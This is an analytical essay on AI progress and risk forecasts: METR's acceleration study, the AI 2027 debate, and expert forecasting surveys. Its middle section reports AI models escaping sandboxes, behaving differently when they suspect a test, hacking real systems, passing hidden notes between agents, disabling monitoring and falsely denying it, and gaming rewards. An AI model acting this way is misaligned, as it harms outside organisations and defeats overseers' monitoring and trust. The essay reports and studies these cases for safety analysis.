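Data from inside companies support the same conclusion. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, writes that tasks at OpenAI and Google are far messier than benchmark tasks, and that the ones AI can complete are much shorter than those it completes on benchmarks. The length of internal OpenAI tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent reliability also grew much more slowly between June and October than one would expect from METR's trend. Naam suspects that benchmark designers inevitably select clear-cut problems, because those are the ones a computer can grade.

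Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from METR's graph about whether AI will bring catastrophe or utopia. This seems too strong if the question is whether any radical change is coming, since steady tenfold growth is less likely if AI is about to stall. But he is right that the graph barely helps us tell whether the change would be catastrophic or utopian, because a longer horizon is as useful for designing a weapon as for designing a medicine.

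### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

AI companies keep their strongest models private, so the public cannot see how fast they are progressing. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, four METR researchers examined internal data at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

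The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 it had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that new hires, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that METR did not think they could have sustained it for a year. METR attributed about 80 percent of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI.

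Anthropic's employees gave higher estimates, saying in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's productivity is not the whole company's. METR also warned that the index covers mostly tasks that are easy to check and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is only a return to a normal pace. METR might also have underestimated the acceleration, since further automation could increase it.

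Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that the details were commercially sensitive and would give others a roadmap for going faster. Even those who saw the hidden evidence could interpret much of it in several ways. Readers of the public version therefore have to rely mostly on METR's judgment, and how much they should update depends on how much they trust METR. It takes no payment from AI companies but relies on them for access. According to Mother Jones, one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it.

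Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, provides some independent support. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found acceleration on three of the group's measures, but these mostly concern programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI, using a measure similar to METR's main one, found only a small increase in its own rate of progress. OpenAI's employees still found AI very valuable, and many used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

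### From a doubling to an explosion

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted report, thinks the study is the most important news about AI risk in years. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that a doubling of overall progress must mean a much larger boost to the researchers.

Cotra works backwards from a doubling of the pace of progress. Models improve both because companies spend more on computing power and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each had been contributing one unit of progress a year. If computing power still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three units from better methods, so researchers must improve them three times as fast. Cotra allows for a figure of 2 to 3. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally,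 the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor, so AI must multiply labor by the square of 2 or 3, which is 4 to 9. Better ideas also become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Cotra therefore settles on a multiplier of about 10, as if each researcher could do ten days of work in one.

She notes that her figure is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR gave the polls little weight and because her figure depends heavily on how much she assumes labor matters relative to experiments. If methods improve 2.5 times as fast, the multiplier is about 16 when labor counts for one third, 6 when it counts for half and 4 when it counts for two thirds.

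If better models speed up the researchers further, the next models will arrive sooner still. Cotra says a naive extrapolation of this loop leads to extreme superintelligence within a year. However, there is little public evidence for the loop. A single bend in the curve, from one steady rate to another about twice as fast, could be the start of an explosion or the result of a large one-time boost to research from AI. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

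Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, now thinks an intelligence explosion will happen in 2027, and said he was "scared, sad, and angry". When he and his colleagues published their scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, the median dates that he, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen gave for AI matching top humans at virtually everything were 2028, 2031 and 2031. By that November they had pushed those back to 2030, 2033 and 2035 between them. After METR's study, the group shortened its timelines.

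In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) approves of the direction but thinks some people are going too far. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, which he believes is lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate. He also asks why anyone needed the report, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this kind of pace for months. The question is fair, because forecasters should change their views only as far as news surprises them. But it is reasonable to discount companies' claims about themselves, and METR had less reason to exaggerate. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration.

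A skeptic quoted in Mother Jones answered that the report "is missing too much" to support such conclusions. Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better concrete evidence. But she thinks a weak sign of something enormous justifies alarm in the meantime, whereas the skeptic wants to see the data first.

### Work that a computer cannot grade

How much alarm is justified depends partly on whether the gains carry over to work that can't be scored automatically. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic checks.

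Training explains part of the difference. Companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. According to Newsroom America, this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI also warns that tasks that are harder to check may not have seen the same speedup. It found no acceleration on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, perhaps because recent training had not focused on tests of that kind, though it had too little early data to be sure. A doubling on Anthropic's index therefore may not mean a doubling in useful research.

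A weakness in today's models may not last. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons differed. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. If the horizon in some field were a hundredth as long as in programming, and both grew tenfold a year, that field would be only two years behind.

### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

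The dispute over these numbers stems from a disagreement about what limits AI progress. In *AI 2027*, companies automate AI research, the automated researchers build better AI researchers, and within about a year the systems far exceed human abilities. Factories and laws matter less in this scenario because a sufficiently capable AI finds ways around most obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to remain limited by how quickly people outside the laboratory can adopt a technology and learn from its failures.

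Both camps accept that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If AI takes over 70 percent of a researcher's work and the rest takes as long as before, the researcher becomes at most 3.3 times as fast, even if AI does its share instantly. Cotra's multiplier of 10 would require AI to take over at least 90 percent of the work. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will eventually take over the remaining work too, which would remove the limit.

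The two sides set out their differences in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that high benchmark scores don't show that a job is easy to automate. An AI could fix software bugs in a test better than any person and still be unable to replace a software engineer. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo and his colleagues concede a gap between benchmarks and useful work but think it is smaller. They consider some of the tests METR uses important evidence of how close automated research is.

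Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that laboratory work alone can produce AI with the full range of human abilities. They think it would have to learn from use in the real world, which limits how fast it can develop. Their opponents answer that an AI as good as top humans at learning and adapting would, by definition, be better than humans at moving on to new tasks, so people could no longer adjust in the usual way, by switching to whatever machines cannot yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and agree that their framework would have failed if someone built and deployed such a system within a decade. The dispute is therefore about whether that can happen so soon.

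The article grew out of a July 2025 workshop whose participants spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Both sides expected AI to pass most existing benchmarks within a few years, but thought it might still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They agreed that alignment (making AI behave as people intend) is unsolved and that current AI should not control critical systems. They also wanted independent audits and warned that rapid progress in secret could be catastrophic.

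Both sides predicted that AIs would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That prediction now seems very cautious, because Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude only a year after the article. A mathematician was directing the work, though, so the prediction about independent discovery may still hold.

The *AI 2027* forecasters also agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that automating part of AI research would speed up the whole "but not dramatically so". Anthropic's safety policy describes a doubling of the pace of progress caused by AI as dramatic acceleration, and on METR's figures this has probably happened while people still direct the research. This is awkward for both camps, because *AI 2027* had associated dramatic acceleration with full automation, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected bottlenecks to prevent it. It is more awkward for Narayanan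 and Kapoor, who have acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if AI can improve itself. But their main claim is about adoption outside the laboratory, and an index of Anthropic's test scores provides no evidence about that.

### Dario Amodei's two forecasts

Forecasters could agree completely about the speed of AI progress and still disagree about whether the outcome will be good. *AI 2027* describes a single course of acceleration that then splits into two endings. In one, the developers race ahead and AI kills everyone. In the other, they slow down in time and keep the systems under human direction, and people become enormously rich.

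Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written separate essays on the transformative and catastrophic outcomes, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Both start from the premise of AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can run as millions of copies, each thinking much faster than a person. Amodei calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thinks it could arrive within a few years.

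In the earlier essay, these geniuses do 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 years. They cure or prevent most diseases, perhaps double the human lifespan, and help poor countries catch up. Amodei rejects the idea that they would transform the world in days, because growing cells and running clinical trials take time. This puts him between *AI 2027* and the normal-technology reading. He accepts that there are bottlenecks like those Narayanan and Kapoor describe, but believes great intelligence can get around many of them.

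In the later essay he imagines the same country of geniuses appearing around 2027 and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The geniuses might have hostile goals of their own. They might help a lone terrorist, or a government might use them to seize permanent power. Even if they did none of this, they could leave much of the workforce unemployed. The knowledge of biology that produces the cures in the first essay would also help someone make a biological weapon.

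Amodei did not change his mind about the technology between the two essays. The first sets the risks aside to describe what people could gain, and the second describes what could prevent those gains. Both are conditional forecasts, and neither gives a probability that would show which future he considers more likely. Which one occurs depends mostly on what governments, companies and the AI systems themselves do. His later advice to the industry is consistent with hoping for the first future and fearing the second. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that in September 2026, while METR was examining Anthropic's data, he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

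### Measurements that bear on the outcome

Time horizons and benchmark indexes measure how fast AI improves at work that a computer can check. OpenAI's internal data and METR's judgment tasks are better evidence of how soon that improvement will matter to employers, and the normal-technology reading depends more on them. But forecasters who expect a golden age and those who expect extinction would predict much the same results on all these measures, so the results don't favor either forecast without a further theory linking the speed of progress to danger.

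The usual theory is that faster progress leaves less time to check each model before it helps to build the next. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July to be low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. The review treated speed as a reason for caution rather than as evidence that anything had gone wrong.

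The theory also assumes that AI speeds up safety research less than other AI research. If it doubled the pace of both, researchers could do as much safety work on each generation of models as before, in half the time. The danger grows if safety work falls behind, which might happen because someone has to judge whether a test of an AI system measures what it is supposed to, and no computer can grade that automatically.

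In one of METR's judgment tasks, the models that could complete many day-long programming tasks did not design a single test of AI that METR's staff found useful. This was one small experiment, with METR's own employees as the judges, and the next models may do better. But it compares progress in making AI more powerful with progress in checking it, which is more relevant to the difference between Amodei's two essays than another doubling of the time horizon would be.

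## How AI systems behave in tests and accidents

A more direct way to judge whether advanced AI will turn out well is to look at what AI systems do when they have a chance to break the rules. By the end of 2026, companies and governments had published a good deal of such evidence, from both deliberate tests and accidents. People still disagree about whether it points to a catastrophic or a transformative future, mainly because they disagree about whether the behavior of today's models helps predict that of much more capable ones.

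### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill every human. They begin with training, which adjusts billions of numbers until a model's output scores well. Programmers don't specify the model's goals, and nobody can yet identify them by inspecting the numbers.

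Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that training a system to do something doesn't reliably give it the goal of doing it. Natural selection favored ancestors who passed on their genes, and it gave them a taste for sugar because sugar supplied calories, yet their descendants invented contraceptives and calorie-free sweeteners. An AI trained to please its users could similarly acquire drives that produce helpful answers in training but very different behavior once it has more options. Even if it hated no one, it would compete with people for energy and materials, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people would lose.

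They also think developers will get only one real attempt. Developers can test an AI only while it is too weak to take over, but they need it to behave well once it is strong enough. If the two situations differ in a way that nobody foresaw, nobody will be left to correct the mistake. Engineers face a similar difficulty with space probes, which they can't bring back for repairs. They sometimes lose probes, even though they understand them far better than anyone understands an AI.

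The book treats the outcome as easier to predict than the path, much as anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water without knowing where each molecule will go. The argument is therefore hard to test in the meantime, because it implies fairly little about how weaker systems will behave.

The philosopher William MacAskill objected in a short review that the comparison with evolution is weak. Developers can watch a model in many situations, including ones chosen to make it fail, and correct it in detail, which natural selection could not do. Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for Asterisk, thought the claim about a single attempt depended on a sudden jump in ability that the book hardly defends. If abilities grow in smaller steps, each generation of models gives developers practice for the next. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had already argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023)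 that researchers can inspect and alter an AI's workings far more freely than those of a brain. On this view, alignment should improve as aircraft safety did, because people find faults, fix them and test again.

### Good behavior from a model that suspects a test

Anthropic tests its models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside it. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the company deliberately weakened the sandbox and ran more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1 percent. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behavior in high-stakes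 situations as low.

But Mythos 5.2 also suspected unusually often that it was being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests on a pre-release version. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. Suppose you think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous, meaning that it would do serious harm if it saw a good opportunity. The model then behaves well in a test. If a dangerous model would behave well 30 percent of the time and a safe one 95 percent, the probability that this one is dangerous falls to

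(0.2 × 0.30)/(0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.06/0.82,

or about 7 percent. If a dangerous model would also behave well 95 percent of the time, because it recognizes the test, the probability stays at 20 percent.

A model may consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, or may reach that conclusion without acting on it. The table therefore includes some intermediate cases. It assumes that a dangerous model behaves well 95 percent of the time when it acts on a suspicion that it is being tested, and 30 percent of the time otherwise.

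| Assumption | Dangerous model behaves well | Safe model behaves well | Probability of danger after good behavior | Probability of danger after bad behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous model never acts on suspicion | 30% | 95% | 7% | 78% |
| It does so half the time | 62.5% | 95% | 14% | 65% |
| It does so 96% of the time | 92.4% | 95% | 19.6% | 28% |
| It always does so | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
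| It never does so, but a safe model often misunderstands the test | 30% | 60% | 11% | 30% |

Anyone who dismisses good behavior in a test because every model would pass it must also dismiss bad behavior in that test. The 1,800 scenarios are closer to one piece of evidence than to 1,800 independent ones, because a model that behaves well only during tests would behave well in all of them.

Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic measures this awareness in automated audits, where an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states looks for cases in which treating the situation as a test affected a concrete choice. The investigator found such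 cases in 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimated whether these effects made the model's behavior better or worse, or by how much.

The audit figures still give some support to the training explanation. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, 36 and 35 percent, but Opus 5.5 broke the sandbox rules in 3.3 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1. Awareness can't explain most of that difference unless Opus 5.5 recognized the sandbox scenarios as tests much more easily than it did the audits.

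Knowing it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether the company's models respect warnings, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the numbers. All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models passed 61 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, but models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The last row of the table covers cases like this, in which a failed test is weaker evidence of danger than it seems.

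A model's belief that it is in a simulation does not excuse every failure. In July 2026 UK AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with real internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the exercise in simulation. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has reasoned that nothing is real.

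If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the fall from 39 to 3.1 percent is unsurprising whether or not Mythos 5.2 is safe, because training suppresses the misbehavior that developers can see, and a more capable model is better at noticing when they are looking. On the engineering view, Anthropic found a fault and reduced it by more than 90 percent in two updates, and test awareness is another fault to work on.

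Researchers could test both readings by repeating the test after suppressing the model's internal signs of suspicion, or by using scenarios the model can't tell from real work. If the rate rose back to around 39 percent, that would be strong evidence against the engineering view's interpretation of the improvement. If it stayed near 3 percent, that would be evidence against the idea that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test. Yudkowsky and Soares could still answer that a model too weak to take over has little to gain by trying, so a low rate would change their view less than a high rate should change their critics' view.

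Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar doubts among its limitations. Test awareness might be more common than the company thinks, and a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The report presents the case for each new model as a set of changes to the case for the last one. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk is low but worries that this method could let Anthropic keep using an argument that is no longer credible, because each change looks small.

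### The Hugging Face incident

Also in July 2026, several models got around the controls that kept them off the internet while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills under reduced safeguards. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the models were trying to complete their evaluations.

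Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) dates the first precursors of the Hugging Face breach to 7 May, when researchers gave an unreleased model tasks that should have been impossible within the limits of the test. The model ran several agents, which began leaving messages for one another. Agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach a week later, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

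Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of a standard method for training models on human feedback, takes this as a serious warning. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main things missing were any view of humans as obstacles to overcome and the ambition to take over completely. He thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, though he admits no model or reference class supports a particular number.

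Yudkowsky and Soares are much more certain than Christiano, but the incident fits their argument too. The agents had no need of a grudge against Hugging Face to break into its systems, because the limits on the test were in the way of their task. This reading makes the agents' lack of larger ambitions less reassuring, since a more capable system with the same habits might find that controlling people helped with its task.

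Those who see a contained failure can point to OpenAI's response. The company published its findings, and *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that two independent research firms released theirs the same day. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists fixes that include stronger limits on network access, monitoring of models' written reasoning, changes to training and a more centralized response to incidents. Still, "contained" is an overstatement, because the breach reached another company two months after the first signs.

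The same two attitudes had appeared in a separate episode, when OpenAI took an internal model offline after it circumvented restrictions. Dean Ball, speaking for OpenAI, recommended careful measurement, transparency and "an engineering mentality". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised OpenAI's decision but wrote that everything was going as people worried about AI had predicted. He accepts learning from failures if developers use them to find the underlying problem, but thinks developers who only patch each new symptom are "sitting on a time bomb".

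The rate of such accidents depends heavily on what one counts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. That is a rate of about four in 481 million, but few of those transcripts can have involved the same opportunity. The UK exercise did involve it, and the rate there was 9 in 43.

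Anthropic's explanation of the incidents partly supports both sides. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, which ordinary engineering can fix, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which are much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. The incidents made Anthropic less certain, and it raised its rating of misalignment risk from very low to low.

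Both views allowed for accidents like these, so what happens after the repairs will do more to distinguish the views than the accidents themselves. The early signs are mixed. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* describes two cases from October. In one, an agent removed a monitoring system and then falsely told the user that it hadn't. No outside system was harmed, but more failures of this kind, particularly concealed ones, would count against the engineering view. That view also expects companies to act on bad test results, and OpenAI had done so when it canceled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that reportedly showed more deception in internal tests than its predecessors.

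A long period without serious escapes, while more capable models had real chances to escape, would count against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. If two such years had an 80 percent chance under the engineering view and a 40 percent chance under theirs, observing them would halve the odds of their view relative to the engineering view. These figures are invented, and the book contains no estimates to use instead.

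### When alignment training carries over

A fix is much more useful if it also works in situations not covered in training. Anthropic researchers tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is a rather different task from resisting temptation. Training models on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

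Training directly on cases like those in the test worked less well, improving the test score but not the results of separate audits. So it matters how Anthropic reduced the sandbox figure to 3.1 percent. If the training cases closely resembled the test, the improvement might not extend much beyond it.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerned particular methods and a few measures on older models. UK AISI's replications contain an example of what Lindsey describes, in which Mythos 5 could state that an attack would harm real people and still carry it out. Whatever it had learned about harm did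 not reliably control its actions.

Yudkowsky and Soares would expect narrow results from a process that rewards behavior without controlling the goals behind it. They can accept that advice on ethical dilemmas improved an older model and still doubt that the effect would persist in a superintelligence, whose options would differ from anything in its training. Christiano has a more immediate concern. He warns that when developers penalize cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping.

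From an engineering perspective, the same experiments look like progress. Researchers compared several kinds of training, found that some carried over better than others, and can now make more use of the ones that did. This illustrates MacAskill's objection to the evolution analogy, because nobody guided natural selection by comparing training methods and choosing the one that taught the right lesson.

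Differences between companies also suggest that developers have considerable influence over how their models behave. The safety company Gray Swan measured how often models exploit loopholes to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The range is an encouraging sign of what careful training can do, but Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that a single developer could cause a catastrophe, so the least careful developer may be the one that matters.

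Researchers could compare the two views by measuring how much worse models behave in unfamiliar situations than in ones like their training, and tracking that gap across model generations. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies that the gap should eventually widen as models gain abilities and options, so their argument would lose support if the gap kept shrinking in tests that the models could not recognize as tests. Growth in the gap despite using the methods that worked best on older models would weaken the engineering view. Lindsey's assessment supports the pessimists' view of current methods, while the results with ethical advice give some reason to think that better methods exist.

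Neither result comes from a system that could overpower its developers. OpenAI warns that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next. On the engineering view, this is manageable if each generation is only somewhat more capable than the last, because developers then have time to notice when their tests stop working. Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one increase in capability to be too large to give developers that time.

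## What forecasters predict, and how accurate they have been

Yudkowsky, Soares and their critics argue mostly without numerical forecasts that anyone could later score. The Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting such forecasts since 2022, starting with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October of that year, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, made forecasts about threats from AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics.

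Over the tournament's four stages, participants discussed the questions in teams and revised their forecasts and written explanations. The institute gave prizes for good explanations. It couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for dates after 2030 it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Under this method, participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest got the best scores.

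### An eightfold gap

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the results for all causes together. The median expert saw a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 percent chance of extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9 percent and 1 percent. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians:

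| AI causes, by | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: AI experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' figure for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports a much larger gap, between 20 and 0.12 percent, among participants who disagreed from the outset. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

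The experts were not a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about extinction, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader of the results suggested that experts willing to spend months debating extinction with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, and therefore to arguments that extinction is a real risk. This may have inflated the experts' figure. But superforecasters are a small community and have often discussed forecasts with one another, so they may share blind spots too.

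The wording of the questions could matter even more. In the institute's survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people were asked for odds, such as 1 in 10,000, than when they were asked for percentages. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That sounds right, but even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups.

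The institute asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among the risks, and both gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters' choice would be consistent with their low estimates of the danger from AI if they thought other people were neglecting it.

### Danger and benefit in the same forecasts

Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute now collects newer forecasts through the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, together with superforecasters and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that asking the same people repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

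The panel forecast AI's dangers in May and June 2026 and its benefits in June and July. Both times, the Forecasting Research Institute described scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table combines the median expert forecasts from the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. A catastrophe again means more than 10 percent of people die within five years.

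| Median expert forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |

Forecasters expect rapid progress to multiply the risk of catastrophe by five and add ten years to American lives. These expectations are compatible because an AI that outperforms the best scientists can do more good and more harm than a capable assistant can, which was also the premise of Amodei's two essays. The panel's optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is also dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a disaster killed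 a tenth of humanity.

A median forecast of 95 years for life expectancy is also consistent with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, because terrible outcomes in a tenth of cases barely change a median, though they would lower an average more. If we assume, in the style of Bostrom's calculation, that every such catastrophe would kill everyone, multiplying life expectancy by the chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 83.3 years for slow progress (0.98 × 85) and 85.5 years for rapid progress (0.90 × 95). Rapid progress is slightly better by this measure, but someone who also counted all the generations that extinction would prevent would almost certainly prefer slow progress.

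Even the rapid scenario falls well short of a post-human transformation, for which Bostrom set a lifespan threshold of 500 years. In that scenario, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 percent a year in 2050, more than twice the recent rate, with a one in ten chance of at least 10 percent. The experts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* expected around 4 percent in a similar scenario. Anyone persuaded by *AI 2027* would find it odd that machines as good as the best humans at almost everything would raise growth to only 4 or 5 percent a year. The panelists seem to have assumed that many of the bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor describe would remain.

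The panel also did not expect people to become much more satisfied with their lives. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a 0-to-10 scale in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advanced. Panelists noted that the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic had barely changed the average. Some also doubted that the wealth from AI would be widely shared, or worried that people would lose their sense of purpose.

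### A larger effect than the panel first expected

In spring 2026 the panel again answered a question from its first survey, in summer 2025, about how much AI will have affected society by 2040. The question uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Narayanan and Kapoor's favorite comparison for AI is electricity, and Vinge's is the rise of humans. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts on average gave a 35 percent chance to level 8, 24 percent to level 9 and 11 percent to level 10.

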